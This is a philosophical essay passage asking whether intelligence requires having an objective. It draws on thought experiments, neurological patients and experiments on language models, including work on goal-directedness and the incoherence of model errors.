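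*Active Inference* (Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent whose model gives a high prior probability to the observations the agent prefers, so wanting cheese takes the form of expecting to find it. When the agent considers an action, it estimates the free energy that would result, which is lower if the action would bring preferred observations or reduce the agent's uncertainty. On this view, a predictor that can act already seems to have everything it needs to pursue goals.

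Critics object that a creature that only wanted to avoid surprise would find a dark, quiet room and stay there. Defenders reply that a living creature does not expect to sit hungry in the dark, so the room would surprise it. If a mouse's model assigns a probability of 10 per cent to being hungry in the dark, the surprise of that observation is about 3.3 bits. If it assigns 90 per cent to finding food and daylight, the surprise of finding them is only about 0.15 bits, so the mouse has a reason to leave.

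This explains why the mouse leaves, but only if its expectation of food resists the evidence. After 100 days in an empty room, a good forecaster would predict another day without food and would not be surprised by it. The mouse has to keep "expecting" food to keep looking for it. An expectation that persists despite contrary evidence and moves a creature to change the world works like Anscombe's shopping list rather than the detective's notes.

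Wilson and colleagues agree that there are two kinds of state. Some researchers want to reduce everything to a single class of expectations, but Wilson and colleagues say their version preserves Hume's distinction, with beliefs about hidden causes in one part of the model and preferences over observations in another. Their example is an agent in a T-shaped maze. It can go left or right, where it may find cheese or an electric shock, or it can first visit a cue that shows where the cheese is. If the agent prefers cheese to a shock, it has a reason to visit the cue and then go to the cheese. If it preferred all observations equally, it could still have a reason to visit the cue, because that would reduce its uncertainty, but it would then have no preference for going to the cheese.

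That agent would still seek information. If it also lost its ability to act, it could only perceive, but on this theory even perception minimises free energy. A system that adjusts its beliefs step by step, keeping each change that lowers free energy, selects beliefs because they score better. This is the best argument that prediction involves an objective, although that objective concerns only how well beliefs fit observations, not what the world should be like.

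But minimising free energy is often only one of several ways to reach a belief. Wilson and colleagues explain that agents use it because exact calculation is usually too difficult, though in simple cases it isn't. When the mechanic calls a car sound, a system can divide 0.45 by 0.50 to find a 90 per cent chance that she is right. Another system could start from a guess of 50 per cent, adjust it until no change improved the fit, and also arrive at 90. Both would hold the same belief on the same evidence, but only the second would have optimised anything to reach it.

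## Minds that know without acting or without wanting

Dividing 0.45 by 0.50 produces a single belief about one car, which is not a mind. Philosophers have imagined minds that lack a body, desires or feelings, and asked what would be left of them. Neurologists have treated patients who lost much of their motivation to brain damage but kept much of their knowledge. These cases test different claims, because a mind that cannot act may still want things, and one without feelings may still have aims. Only an intelligent mind that pursues nothing would refute the constitutive claim.

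### Minds that only think

In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew every force in nature and the position of every object at one instant. If it could also analyse all this information, nothing would be uncertain to it, and it would see the future as clearly as the past. Laplace used this example to explain that people need probability because they are ignorant. He called the being "une intelligence" without mentioning any aims, so he evidently thought its knowledge was enough to justify the name.

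Laplace's example is only weak evidence about wanting, because he did not say that the intellect wanted nothing. It is a better test of whether knowledge requires action. Suppose the intellect must announce whether a lamp will be on at noon, and somebody has wired the lamp to do the opposite of whatever it announces. No announcement can be right, although the intellect can know what it will announce and what the lamp will then do. If it could not make announcements, it would know just as much about the world and would avoid the problem.

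The argument that a thinker needs an objective to choose what to think about also does not apply to the intellect, because the intellect can think about everything. It is therefore a poor model for any mind with limited time.

Aristotle's god does nothing but think. In the *Metaphysics*, it thinks about its own thinking, because that is the best possible object of thought. It moves the heavens without acting on them, because they love it. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle finds it absurd to picture gods signing contracts or returning deposits. He rules out every practical activity and concludes that the gods only contemplate.

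Aristotle's god has no pursued objective, because it never chooses between options. A defender of the constitutive claim could reply that contemplation is a goal the god always achieves, and Aristotle does say that the god enjoys its thinking. But a passenger can enjoy the sun on her face without having chosen it over anything else. The example's weakness is that the god thinks about only one thing and never has to learn or predict anything. Someone who understands intelligence as skill at working things out could therefore doubt that the god is intelligent.

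### The Weather Watchers

The philosopher Galen Strawson invented a more ordinary kind of thinker in *Mental Reality* (1994). His Weather Watchers are rooted to the ground and take a deep interest in the local weather. They have sensations, thoughts, beliefs, emotions and desires, but they cannot behave in any way and are not even disposed to. A Weather Watcher who wants sunshine therefore differs from a paralysed man who wants a drink, because the man would reach for the glass if he could.

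Strawson's Weather Watchers have neither the bodily ability to act nor the disposition to act, but they still have desires. A Weather Watcher who hopes for a dry Thursday is disappointed when it rains. The thought experiment therefore separates mind from action, but it does not show that a mind could exist without wanting anything.

A Weather Watcher never uses her hopes to choose an action, so strictly speaking they are not a pursued objective. But this is a weak reason to count her as a counterexample to the constitutive claim, because defenders of the claim could easily revise it to say that an intelligent mind must want something, whether or not its wants guide any choices. She might also choose what to think about, since Strawson is concerned with public behaviour, not mental activities such as arithmetic.

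Milligan (2007), in *Whimsical Desires*, supports Strawson with examples of desires that no action could satisfy, such as wanting the past to have been different. Milligan argues that a trivial desire can gain seriousness from an important one. This is a reply to the worry that some of the examples, such as wanting the sun to shine on a remote future date, may seem to be idle fancies and not real desires. For example, a man's close friend has written a paper arguing that a strange substance on a distant planet is water. If the man understands the paper and badly wants his friend to be right, he also wants the substance to be water, though he can't change the planet's chemistry and would otherwise not care about it.

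The man would act if he believed that some action would help, but Milligan argues that calling this a disposition to act stretches the idea of a disposition too far. He accepts Strawson's rule that the conditions which trigger a disposition cannot include turning something into an agent. Without that rule, a heap of chemicals would be disposed to applaud at the end of an opera, because it would applaud if somebody arranged it into an opera lover. Milligan adds that the conditions cannot include a change in someone's beliefs about what is desirable or about which acts would bring it about. Otherwise Gandhi would have been disposed to commit serial murder, since he might have committed it if he had come to think it desirable.

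These rules also create a difficulty for the weather mind, which would take an umbrella only if engineers gave it a body and a wish to stay dry. Under Strawson's rule, it has at most a disposition to acquire the disposition that some philosophers identify with belief. Milligan cites Smith's *Galen Strawson and the Weather Watchers* (1998) for the view that the distinction between having a disposition and being disposed to acquire it is a quibble. Milligan disagrees, because a man disposed to murder is wicked, while a man who might become so disposed is at worst morally weak.

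Milligan seems right that the difference matters. Anyone who agrees must either deny that the weather mind has beliefs or deny that believing is a disposition to act. The Weather Watchers are a reason to choose the second option, because they seem to believe that it is raining without being disposed to do anything about it. If they can, the weather mind can have beliefs too, and we don't need to imagine what it would do with an umbrella.

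### Taking away feeling as well

Strawson thinks that wanting is more closely tied to pleasure and displeasure than to action. Roughley, in *Wanting and Affect*, agrees that wanting is not a disposition to act, but sees no reason to think it is a disposition to feel pleasure or displeasure either. People want their children to do well after they themselves have died, when they will not be there to enjoy it. A cleaner who knocks on an office door wants to empty the bin, but she need not look forward to emptying it or suffer at the thought of a full bin.

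Roughley therefore imagines the Disaffected Weather Watchers, who have also lost the ability to feel pleasure or displeasure. They still set standards for the weather, such as "let it be dry on Thursday", and note whether the weather meets them. Roughley considers this the core of wanting, though he admits that people might not ordinarily call it "wanting".

Roughley says that the Watchers could not want things if they lost the ability to believe, because wanting something to be the case requires some idea of what it is for things to be the case. He adds that believing arguably does not depend on wanting. If so, the Watchers could lose their standards too, and they would then notice and predict the weather but want nothing. Roughley does not defend this last step in any detail, and a supporter of the constitutive claim would reject it.

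### What fixes the beliefs of an inert mind

Functionalists have a more basic objection to the Weather Watchers. Crane's *Mental Causation and Mental Reality* explains that functionalism identifies mental states with their dispositional connections to perceptions, actions and other mental states. A belief that it is raining is then roughly the state that rain causes and that leads people who want to stay dry to fetch umbrellas. If a creature cannot act, a functionalist can ask what makes one of its states a belief about rain rather than a hope for rain or a state with no meaning.

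Perception and inference can help settle what a Watcher believes. Suppose she has an internal state that appears whenever rain falls on her, disappears when the sky clears, and regularly produces the state she is in when the ground is wet. This pattern is a good reason to call the first state a belief that it is raining.

Telling a forecast from a wish is harder. Suppose a Disaffected Weather Watcher has two states that both represent Thursday as dry. When Thursday turns out wet, only one of them changes. That state works like the notes of Anscombe's detective, so it was probably a forecast, while the other works like the shopping list. But the unchanged state could also be a belief that the Watcher stubbornly refuses to revise. In a person, behaviour would help to show whether it was a wish or a belief, because someone who stubbornly believed that the day was dry would leave her umbrella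 at home.

The functionalist objection therefore seems stronger against the Watchers' wants than against their beliefs. A mind with only beliefs would be an easier case, especially if it could answer questions, as the weather mind can.

Strawson counts something as a mental being only if it is capable of experience, meaning that there is something it is like to be it, so he would not rely on functional connections to defend the Watchers. He considers a man, Louis, who is in a dreamless sleep but still believes that water is wet and intends to go to Paris next week. Strawson compares Louis's brain to a compact disc of a Beethoven quartet that nobody is playing. The disc contains no music, but it can produce the quartet in the right machine, and Louis's brain can produce the right thoughts when he wakes.

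On this view, an unconscious weather mind would have no beliefs, however good its forecasts were, because it would lack experience, not because it would lack desires. Strawson admits that this is an intuition, and someone who doesn't share it could hold that an unconscious system can have knowledge. Even if he is right, a conscious weather mind would meet his requirement, and he gives no reason to think that it would also need an objective.

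### Aims without feeling

In *Sentience and Moral Status*, the philosopher David Chalmers imagines Vulcans, named after the unemotional characters in *Star Trek*. They consciously perceive, think and act, but never experience pleasure, pain, happiness or suffering. They may still devote themselves to science or to helping their neighbours because they judge these aims to be important. Chalmers argues that a being can matter morally without the capacity to suffer, because he thinks it would be monstrous to kill a Vulcan to save an hour's drive.

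Philosophers disagree about whether Vulcans want anything. Some hold that a desire involves a feeling of pleasure or satisfaction when it is fulfilled, or at the prospect of fulfilling it. If they are right, Vulcans have no desires. Chalmers replies that Vulcans have goals, believe that these are worth pursuing and do what they think will achieve them, which is how desires normally work. He also cites neuroscientists who distinguish wanting from liking and argue that the brain's systems for motivation and pleasure can each operate without the other.

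This reply succeeds for objectives, however we define "desire". A Vulcan who chooses the experiment that will do more for science is ranking outcomes and acting on the ranking. The Vulcan case therefore tests whether having an objective requires feeling, but it doesn't settle whether intelligence requires an objective, because Vulcans have both intelligence and objectives.

Immanuel Kant described a more relevant case in his lectures, in a passage that Chalmers quotes. Kant thought that rational beings who lost the capacity for pleasure and displeasure would know all objects without being moved by them, however much their knowledge grew. Chalmers reads this as a doubt about whether Vulcans could be motivated. But Kant also assumed that these beings would keep their knowledge. He and Chalmers would disagree about whether minds without feeling could pursue science, though neither suggests that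 such minds would know less science.

Strawson imagined similar beings, the Aldebaranians, who have beliefs, sensations and thoughts but no feelings of pleasure or displeasure. He holds that wanting requires such feelings, so on his view the Aldebaranians would want nothing. They would then be better counterexamples than the Weather Watchers, but only for people who accept both his view of desire and his description of the Aldebaranians' beliefs.

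### Acting well without understanding

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described the opposite case, a machine that converses sensibly without understanding. Its programmers have listed every sensible conversation up to a certain length. When somebody types a remark, the machine finds a listed conversation whose opening matches the conversation so far and types the next line. Its replies could be as sensible as a person's, but Block thought it had the intelligence of a toaster. He attributed the only intelligence in its replies to the programmers.

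Nobody could build a useful version. If a person could make any of 1,000 sensible remarks at each of 10 turns, the list would need about 10^30 replies. With each reply printed on a one-gram card, the list would weigh about 170 times as much as the Earth.

Strawson gives a much simpler example of the same gap between performance and thought. A device has a square hole and a round hole slightly wider than the square's side, say 20 and 21 millimetres. A disc that just fits the round hole is too wide for the square one, while a tile that just fits the square hole measures about 28 millimetres from corner to corner, so it cannot fall through the round one. The device sorts discs from tiles without any circuits, and few people would say that it has worked anything out.

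Block's machine, like the thermostat, suggests that success at a goal is not sufficient for intelligence. With a large enough table, the machine could score well on Legg and Hutter's measure, which depends only on what an agent does. An observer could also find it helpful to suppose that the machine wanted to keep the conversation going, a goal it could reliably achieve without being intelligent.

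Some people would call the machine intelligent anyway, because they judge one another by behaviour. Others distrust their intuitions about a machine heavier than a planet. Both responses are reasonable, but anyone who rejects Block's verdict still has to explain why looking up a stored answer should count as thinking when the list is long but not when it is short.

### What imagining a mind can establish

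A description can sound coherent and still contain a contradiction. One example is a man in a village whose rule is to shave all the villagers who do not shave themselves, and nobody else. No such man can exist, because if he shaves himself, he breaks the rule, and if he doesn't, the rule requires him to. The description of a mind that has beliefs but no wants could also contain a contradiction.

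Nobody seems to have found such a contradiction without first assuming a disputed connection between belief and desire. The argument that beliefs guide action, for example, succeeds only if guiding action is part of what a belief is. But failing to find a contradiction does not prove there is none, and people who already accept the connection will say they cannot really imagine such a mind.

If the constitutive claim follows from the meaning of "intelligence", one coherent description of an intelligent mind without an objective refutes it, even if nobody could ever build one. But the claim might instead resemble the discovery that water contains hydrogen. People in 1700 could easily imagine water without hydrogen because they had never heard of hydrogen, and this was no evidence about what water contains. Intelligence could similarly depend on some process in the brain that also produces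 wants. Imagined minds are poor evidence against a claim of that kind, and real minds with damaged motivation are more informative.

### Patients who start almost nothing

The basal ganglia are groups of nerve cells deep in the brain that help people select and start actions. Damage to them on both sides can cause auto-activation deficit, a rare condition in which people do almost nothing on their own initiative but respond when prompted.

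In 1984 the French neurologist Dominique Laplane and his colleagues described three patients who had developed the condition after toxic damage to the brain. They had normal intellectual abilities and little or no trouble moving. Patients like these may sit for hours doing nothing, and some say afterwards that their minds were empty. Laplane's patients became active when somebody gave them something to do. Two of them also had repetitive habits that resembled compulsions, so they still did some things unprompted.

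Neurologists also call this condition, or one very like it, athymhormia, from Greek words for mood and impulse. Habib (2004), in *Athymhormia and Disorders of Motivation in Basal Ganglia Disease*, cites a survey of British neurologists and psychiatrists about disorders of drive and motivation. Fewer than half thought these disorders were distinct from depression, and only 52 per cent thought they could indicate damage to the basal ganglia.

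A depressed person's inactivity does not show that she wants nothing, because she may badly want to feel better but have no hope of it. Patients with auto-activation deficit usually do not describe this kind of distress. They lose most self-started activity but keep much of their knowledge and reasoning, so their condition is a test of whether those abilities depend on a continuing drive to pursue things.

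Their normal scores suggest they do not, but the scores may overestimate what the patients can do. An examiner tells a patient what the problem is, when to start and when to stop. Patients would probably do much worse on a test that asked them to find a problem worth solving. If Weinbaum and Veitas are right that general intelligence begins with forming problems, ordinary tests don't measure the part of intelligence these patients have lost.

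### Force and money

People normally try harder when more is at stake. In *Common and Distinct Neural Substrates for Approach- and Avoidance-Motivated Actions*, how hard 29 participants squeezed a grip varied with how much money they expected to win or lose. People can do this without being aware of the stakes. In *How the brain translates money into force*, participants squeezed harder for larger sums even when they could not report the amount.

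The neuroscientist Liane Schmidt and her colleagues used the same action to study auto-activation deficit in *Disconnecting force from money* (2008). They compared 13 patients with the condition and damage to the basal ganglia on both sides with 13 unmedicated patients with Parkinson's disease, which also often causes apathy. In one task, they told the patients how hard to squeeze. In the other, the amount of money the patients could win depended on how hard they squeezed. They also measured the patients' skin conductance, which rises when people sweat, as a sign of their emotional response to the money.

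The patients with auto-activation deficit responded to the instructions much as the patients with Parkinson's disease did, so they could understand the task and control their grip. Their skin also responded similarly to the money. But they did not squeeze harder for larger sums, while the patients with Parkinson's disease did. Schmidt and colleagues conclude that the damage disconnects movement from the emotional evaluation of possible rewards.

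Healthy people can respond to a sum of money that they cannot report, while these patients did not adjust their effort to sums that their bodies had registered. Knowing how much is at stake and making an effort for it therefore each seem able to occur without the other.

However, the skin results make the patients less like the weather mind. If money still excited them, they may have wanted it but been unable to turn that desire into effort. On Roughley's view, which treats wanting as setting a standard, they could have wanted it as much as anyone. In that respect they would resemble the Weather Watchers. The evidence is not conclusive, because skin also responds when something merely catches a person's attention.

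The study was also small. A simple comparison of two groups of 13 has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of slightly more than one standard deviation, so the experiment could have missed a moderate difference in how the groups responded to instructions or to the sight of money. The evidence that the patients failed to squeeze harder for more money is stronger than the evidence that they were otherwise normal.

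### High scores and ruinous choices

In 1985 Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described an accountant known as EVR, who had lost parts of both frontal lobes when surgeons removed a brain tumour. Afterwards he still scored well above average on intelligence tests. But he put his savings into a business with a partner others had warned him about, and went bankrupt. He lost several jobs and went through two divorces. He could spend hours comparing the menus, seating and atmosphere of restaurants and still not decide where to eat.

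EVR still had desires and the ability to act. He wanted to earn money and to marry, and he tried to do both, but he had lost much of his ability to choose well in his own life. His case therefore tests whether intelligence is the same as success at one's goals. He scored higher than most people on the intelligence tests but would have ranked well below them in success at his own goals.

When Jeffrey Saver and Damasio tested him again for a study published in 1991, he could suggest sensible responses to imagined social problems and predict their consequences as well as other people could. This supports a distinction between working out what to do and doing it. A follower of McCarthy could answer, as with the sunk-cost errors, that EVR had lost a part of intelligence that the tests missed.

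EVR's case also gives some support to the advantage claim. Spending an hour comparing restaurants achieves little if any of them would serve a decent dinner, and most people soon stop caring which is best. Damasio later argued that feelings help people discard bad options before they begin to reason. If so, a mind without feelings might waste much of its thinking. But EVR could still reason about the options, so his trouble with restaurants suggests that feelings help direct intelligence, not that intelligence requires them.

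### Whether the patients are exceptions

Laplane's patients learned to speak, count and reason when they were healthy and motivated, so their abilities might be left over from a life of pursuing goals. A defender of the constitutive claim can point this out, but it supports the origin claim instead. A pianist who learned to play only for applause can still play after she stops caring about it. If intelligence consisted partly in pursuing goals, losing most of that pursuit should have damaged the patients' intelligence immediately, however they had acquired it.

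The defender's better reply is that the patients still pursue goals when somebody asks them to. A patient who multiplies 17 by 6 on request has taken on the goal of answering. No clinical test can avoid this, because a patient who pursued nothing would not answer, and the examiner could not tell whether he knew the answer. The patients therefore have weak goals supplied by other people, and their cases cannot show that intelligence would survive without goals.

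Laplane's patients still showed normal intellectual abilities after their drive had fallen to a small fraction of what it was. These cases count against the view that intelligence rises and falls with the strength of someone's motivation. The constitutive claim, that having an objective is part of what it is to be intelligent, could still be true if even the faintest goal is enough and a stronger one adds no intelligence.

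The time between questions is more of a problem. Suppose an examiner asks a patient to multiply 17 by 6 at ten o'clock and 14 by 8 at eleven, and in between the patient sits with what he later calls an empty mind. It would be strange to say that his intelligence disappeared at one minute past ten and came back at eleven. Louis doesn't raise this problem when he is asleep, because he still has the standing intention to go to Paris, but the patient may have very few standing intentions.

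The defender's most plausible reply is that the patient remains intelligent all morning because he can take on a goal whenever somebody gives him one. But this replaces the constitutive claim with a weaker one, that an intelligent mind must be able to take on an objective. A mind could meet this requirement while pursuing no objective, like Google Maps between requests.

| Mind | Does it know? | Does it want? | Does it act? |
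|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace's intellect | Yes, everything | Laplace does not say | Laplace does not say |
| Aristotle's god | Yes, but perhaps only itself | It enjoys thinking and lacks nothing | It only thinks |
| Weather Watchers | Yes, unless belief requires a disposition to act | Yes | No |
| Disaffected Weather Watchers | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, if setting a standard is wanting | No |
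| Kant's unmoved knowers | Yes | No | No |
| Vulcans | Yes | They have aims, but no feelings about them | Yes |
| Block's machine | No | Only in the eyes of an observer | It converses well |
| Patients with auto-activation deficit | Yes | Unclear, and perhaps more than they show | Rarely, unless somebody prompts them |
| EVR | Yes | Yes | Yes, often with bad results |

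## Language models as a test case

Large language models develop in roughly the reverse order from a patient with auto-activation deficit, who acquires his knowledge while he still wants things and then loses most of his drive. Developers first train a network to predict text, then use rewards to train it to carry out tasks. They can keep a copy from each stage, so researchers can test what the network could do before anyone rewarded it for achieving anything.

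Researchers call the network at the end of the first stage a base model. The second stage takes several forms. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose between pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict their choices, and its predictions serve as the reward. Developers also reward results that a program can check, such as the right answer to a sum or code that passes its tests. Models trained this way usually write long chains of reasoning before they answer.

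If intelligence requires an objective and base models have none, then whatever intelligence the finished model has must come from reward training. But if intelligence can exist without an objective, the base model should already have much of it. On Patel's view, predicting the next token is itself a goal, so the model has an objective during both pretraining and reward training, and one can still ask what the second objective adds.

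### Simulators and characters

In the 2022 essay *Simulators*, a pseudonymous writer called janus argued that it is a mistake to ask what a base model wants. A model given the opening of a landlord's letter demanding rent continues it with deadlines and threats, but it writes excuses if the letter is from the tenant. The same network produces both letters, and janus thinks the goals belong to the characters. On this view the network is a simulator, related to its characters somewhat as the laws of physics are to animals, and in principle it could simulate a character with any goal.

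On this view, a base model is a real counterpart of the weather mind: it knows a great deal but does not favour landlord or tenant. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema et al., 2026) similarly describes language models before reward training as dynamical systems but not optimisers.

Yudkowsky objected in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that predicting what someone writes can be harder than writing it. A doctor can copy a blood test result from the laboratory's report into her notes, but a model predicting those notes has to infer the result from the symptoms. The network may therefore need more knowledge than any of the characters it simulates. This corrects the view that the model is no cleverer than those characters, but it doesn't give the model a goal of its own.

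An objection about who has the goals is harder to answer. When a base model writes a grandmaster's moves, janus attributes the aim of winning to the grandmaster, but the grandmaster consists only of the network's calculations. Denying that the network wants to win is then like saying that a hungry man doesn't want dinner and only a pattern in his brain does. A defender of janus can reply that the man's hunger persists when the subject changes, while the grandmaster's goal disappears as soon as the text moves on to gardening.

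That reply works less well after reward training, which makes the model answer as the same helpful assistant in almost every conversation. A simulator that always plays one part is hard to distinguish from someone who has that character. The simulator view therefore suits base models best, and how much reward training changes them is partly an empirical question.

### What reward training did to prediction

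In *Predicting vs. Acting*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) found that an earlier generation of models trained to act predicted text less well than their base versions, which suggests that pursuing goals does not improve every part of intelligence. They used nine collections of text to compare two base models, Llama 2 and OLMo, with versions that developers had tuned by RLHF. They measured perplexity, which expresses how uncertain a model is about the next token. A model with a perplexity of 8 is as uncertain as if it had to choose among 8 equally likely tokens.

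The tuned models did worse on all nine collections. This is unsurprising for the web pages and scientific papers, but some collections were conversations between people and assistants, the kind of text the tuning had prepared them for. Li and colleagues also had Llama 2 predict the last word of narrative passages and counted how many wrong words it ranked above the right one. This count ignores the exact probabilities, so it doesn't penalise a model merely for being overconfident.

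| Llama 2 version | Last word correct | Average number of wrong words ranked higher |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, base | 68.4% | 7.6 |
| 7 billion parameters, tuned | 56.7% | 10.0 |
| 70 billion parameters, base | 67.6% | 6.2 |
| 70 billion parameters, tuned | 66.5% | 8.6 |

In the larger model, tuning barely reduces accuracy, but the tuned version still ranks more wrong words above the right one than the untuned version does.

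The tuned models had become very good at predicting their own text. When they continued it, they gave the most likely next token an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with well below 0.7 for base models. Li and colleagues collected 100 continuations of each of 80 prompts and found that the tuned models' continuations often repeated the same phrases in the same order. On average, the most common run of ten tokens appeared in 60 per cent of a tuned model's continuations.

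Li and colleagues suggest that these phrases work as an outline. A long answer can go wrong at any token, and each mistake makes further mistakes more likely. If each token has a 1 per cent chance of ruining the answer, fewer than 1 in 100 answers of 500 tokens will avoid being ruined, but if the chance is 0.1 per cent, about 61 in 100 will. An agent can plan further ahead if it can rely on what it will do later, whereas a predictor of other people's writing has to allow for everything they might write. Li and colleagues conclude that a network of fixed size must trade the ability to plan ahead against the ability to predict other people's writing.

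Their results count against the advantage claim in its broadest form, since training towards a goal made these models worse at prediction, which many people regard as central to intelligence. But the models may have lost less knowledge than their scores suggest. Predicting an arbitrary web page includes predicting its spelling mistakes and false claims, so a model that has learned to avoid falsehoods will score worse on a page full of them without knowing any less. When Li and colleagues trained the tuned models further on the nine collections, the models still did not catch up with base models that had received the same training. The skill was therefore not easy to recover, but Li and colleagues leave open whether the tuned models still had it in some form.

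### Stating the right choice and making another

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model acts on what it has worked out in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*. They placed Google's Gemma2 models in an imaginary room with coloured buttons. Each button gives a random reward around its own average, and the player has 50 presses to collect as much reward as possible. Playing well requires trying buttons the player has rarely pressed as well as those that have given high rewards.

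A standard algorithm called UCB, for upper confidence bound, scores each button by its average reward so far plus a bonus that shrinks as the player presses that button more often. Buttons that nobody has pressed come first, so if the player has tried four buttons out of five, UCB selects the fifth, however high the rewards from the other four have been.

Schmied and colleagues instructed the largest model, with 27 billion parameters, to write out the algorithm, calculate the scores and act on them. It correctly identified the button with the highest score in 87 per cent of cases. In those cases, it pressed that button only 21 per cent of the time, and 58 per cent of the time (the paper's introduction gives 64) it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried.

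Like the accountant EVR, the model could work out what to do without doing it. But its case is weaker evidence than EVR's that it understood what it was ignoring, because the instructions supplied the method, and someone can follow a method without seeing its point. The model's choices were not aimless either, since pressing the best button so far is a reasonable way to collect reward for a player who thinks only about the next press.

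When the experimenters had every button pressed once at the start, the same model came close to UCB's results without further training. It could use information about the buttons well enough, but did not gather it on its own.

Schmied and colleagues then used reward to train the two smaller models, which had 2 and 9 billion parameters. Both came closer to the results of always pressing the best button, and the smallest also tried more buttons. In noughts and crosses, the smallest model's average score against an opponent that moved at random rose from 0.15 to 0.75, where 1 is a win. Against a near-perfect opponent, it went from losing almost every game to drawing on average. Reward can therefore improve how a model acts, but Schmied and colleagues did not train the largest model, so their results don't show how far reward would have closed the gap there.

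Schmied and colleagues also improved the smallest model without rewarding it. They trained it to copy UCB's choices from 32,000 recorded games, and it then did about as well as UCB itself. This is training in prediction, because the model learned which button an expert would press next. A network can therefore learn to pursue reward effectively without receiving any, at least if it has a good enough example to copy.

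### Using an ability to the full

A model that builds a poor tower may be bad at building or may not be making full use of its skill. The formal measures of goal-directedness described earlier mostly do not separate these. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the tendency to use one's resources and abilities to achieve a given goal, and calculate it as follows:

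goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result with its abilities − random result)

Suppose a model has to stack two blocks as high as possible, and blocks chosen at random make a tower of 15 centimetres on average. One model measures blocks accurately enough to average 17.4 centimetres, but its towers average only 16.6. Its goal-directedness score is its actual gain over random choice divided by the gain it was capable of, which is 1.6 / 2.4, or about 0.67. A second model also averages 16.6, but it measures so badly that it could not have done better, so it scores 1.6 / 1.6, or 1. The second model is therefore more goal-directed by this measure, even though it is less capable and its towers are no taller.

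Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively, but they accept that this correction could in theory handle some of their problem cases, such as a stone that is said to want cheese. A stone's best performance is the same as its random performance, so the formula would divide zero by zero and give no score.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. They ran each task 30 times for each number of blocks, from three to five. Each block was between 5 and 10 centimetres high, and a model could measure it any number of times, with a typical error of 10 per cent. They first gave each model the parts of the task separately, such as estimating the height of one block. They then simulated how well the model would do on the whole task if it performed each part as well as it had separately.

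Most models fell short of that standard, usually because they took too few measurements when measuring was only the first step of a task. Encouraging instructions helped only a little. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came so close to full goal-directedness that the experiment could not rule it out. They were the newest of the eight models, so goal pursuit might rise with capability, but eight models from three companies are too few to establish a trend.

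A model's score was fairly consistent across tasks and did not simply follow its performance, which gives some reason to treat goal-directedness as a separate trait. But the calculation assumes that a model that can do each part of a task can also do them all together. Keeping track of five blocks while planning a tower may itself be an ability, and a model that lacked it would seem less goal-directed than it was. The experimenters also chose the goals, so a high score would show that a model works diligently towards goals it is given, but not whether it would pursue any if left alone.

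### Whether more intelligent systems are more coherent

The AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2023) proposed that greater intelligence usually makes behaviour less coherent, meaning that a single goal explains it less well. To test this, he recruited 14 colleagues and friends with research experience in neuroscience or machine learning. Four of them listed 60 animals, people, organisations and machine learning models. One group then ranked all 60 by intelligence, and another ranked them by coherence without knowing his hypothesis. Within each category, the entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

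Sohl-Dickstein calls the survey a pilot study. The judges largely agreed about intelligence but differed widely about coherence, so they may have understood the question in different ways. He also suggests that crows might be as coherent as sea anemones and only seem less so because people understand fewer of their actions. *notes on the hot mess theory of ai misalignment* replies that the survey and the arguments around it are too weak to support his conclusion, and that people worried about AI should ask how much influence a system has on its surroundings.

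The survey's wording also favours simple things. Respondents judged how well the entity's behaviour fits "a single fixed utility function", and few things fit that better than a thermostat. A woman who wants to raise her children, finish a novel and keep her friends fits it less well, though she has more goals. The survey is therefore some evidence against the idea that intelligence narrows a mind to one goal, but it hardly bears on whether a mind needs goals at all.

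A less coherent system can still be better at achieving its goals if it has more ability. Sohl-Dickstein suggests calculating a system's effective ability by multiplying its total ability by the share of that ability that works coherently. An animal with an ability of 10 and a share of 0.9 would have an effective ability of 9, while one with an ability of 100 and a share of 0.5 would have 50.

Hägele and colleagues, who include Sohl-Dickstein, replaced the judges with measurements. They gave models the same task at least 30 times and split the errors into a consistent part, bias, and an inconsistent part, variance. In the simplest case:

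average squared error = bias² + variance

They define error-incoherence as variance divided by total error. Three kitchen scales that each weigh a 100-gram weight four times show how it works.

| Readings in grams | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110, 110, 110, 110 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 90, 110, 90, 110 | 0 | 100 | 1 |
| 100, 110, 100, 110 | 25 | 25 | 0.5 |

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025, on science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. On every kind of task, errors became less consistent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. The researchers also divided the answers to each science question into those with more reasoning than usual and those with less. The answers with more reasoning were markedly less consistent, though about as accurate, so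 the pattern isn't only due to hard questions taking longer.

The effect of model size was mixed. As Qwen3 models grew to 32 billion parameters, their errors became more consistent on easy questions but tended to become less so on the hardest ones. Hägele and colleagues describe the trend on the hardest questions as noisy, and the Llama 3 family did not follow it on the general-knowledge questions. Averaging several answers to the same question made the results more consistent, as one would expect.

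*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that a model with a variance of 0.001 and a far smaller bias would count as extremely incoherent while making almost no errors, whereas a rock would count as perfectly coherent. On the measure used for software repairs, a model's incoherence on a single test equals its pass rate. If its code passes the test 90 per cent of the time, the average error is 0.1 and the variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so the incoherence, which is the variance divided by the error, is 0.9. If the code never passes, the incoherence is 0.

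This alone could not explain the finding about long runs, because errors there were generally larger as well as less consistent. But it is a good reason not to treat incoherence as the absence of a goal. An archer aiming at the bull's-eye may still land her arrows all around it, with high variance and no bias.

One of the paper's experiments fits this reading. Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step to the lowest point of a bowl-shaped mathematical surface. Bias fell much faster than variance as the networks got larger. They learned where the program was heading before they could reliably follow it there.

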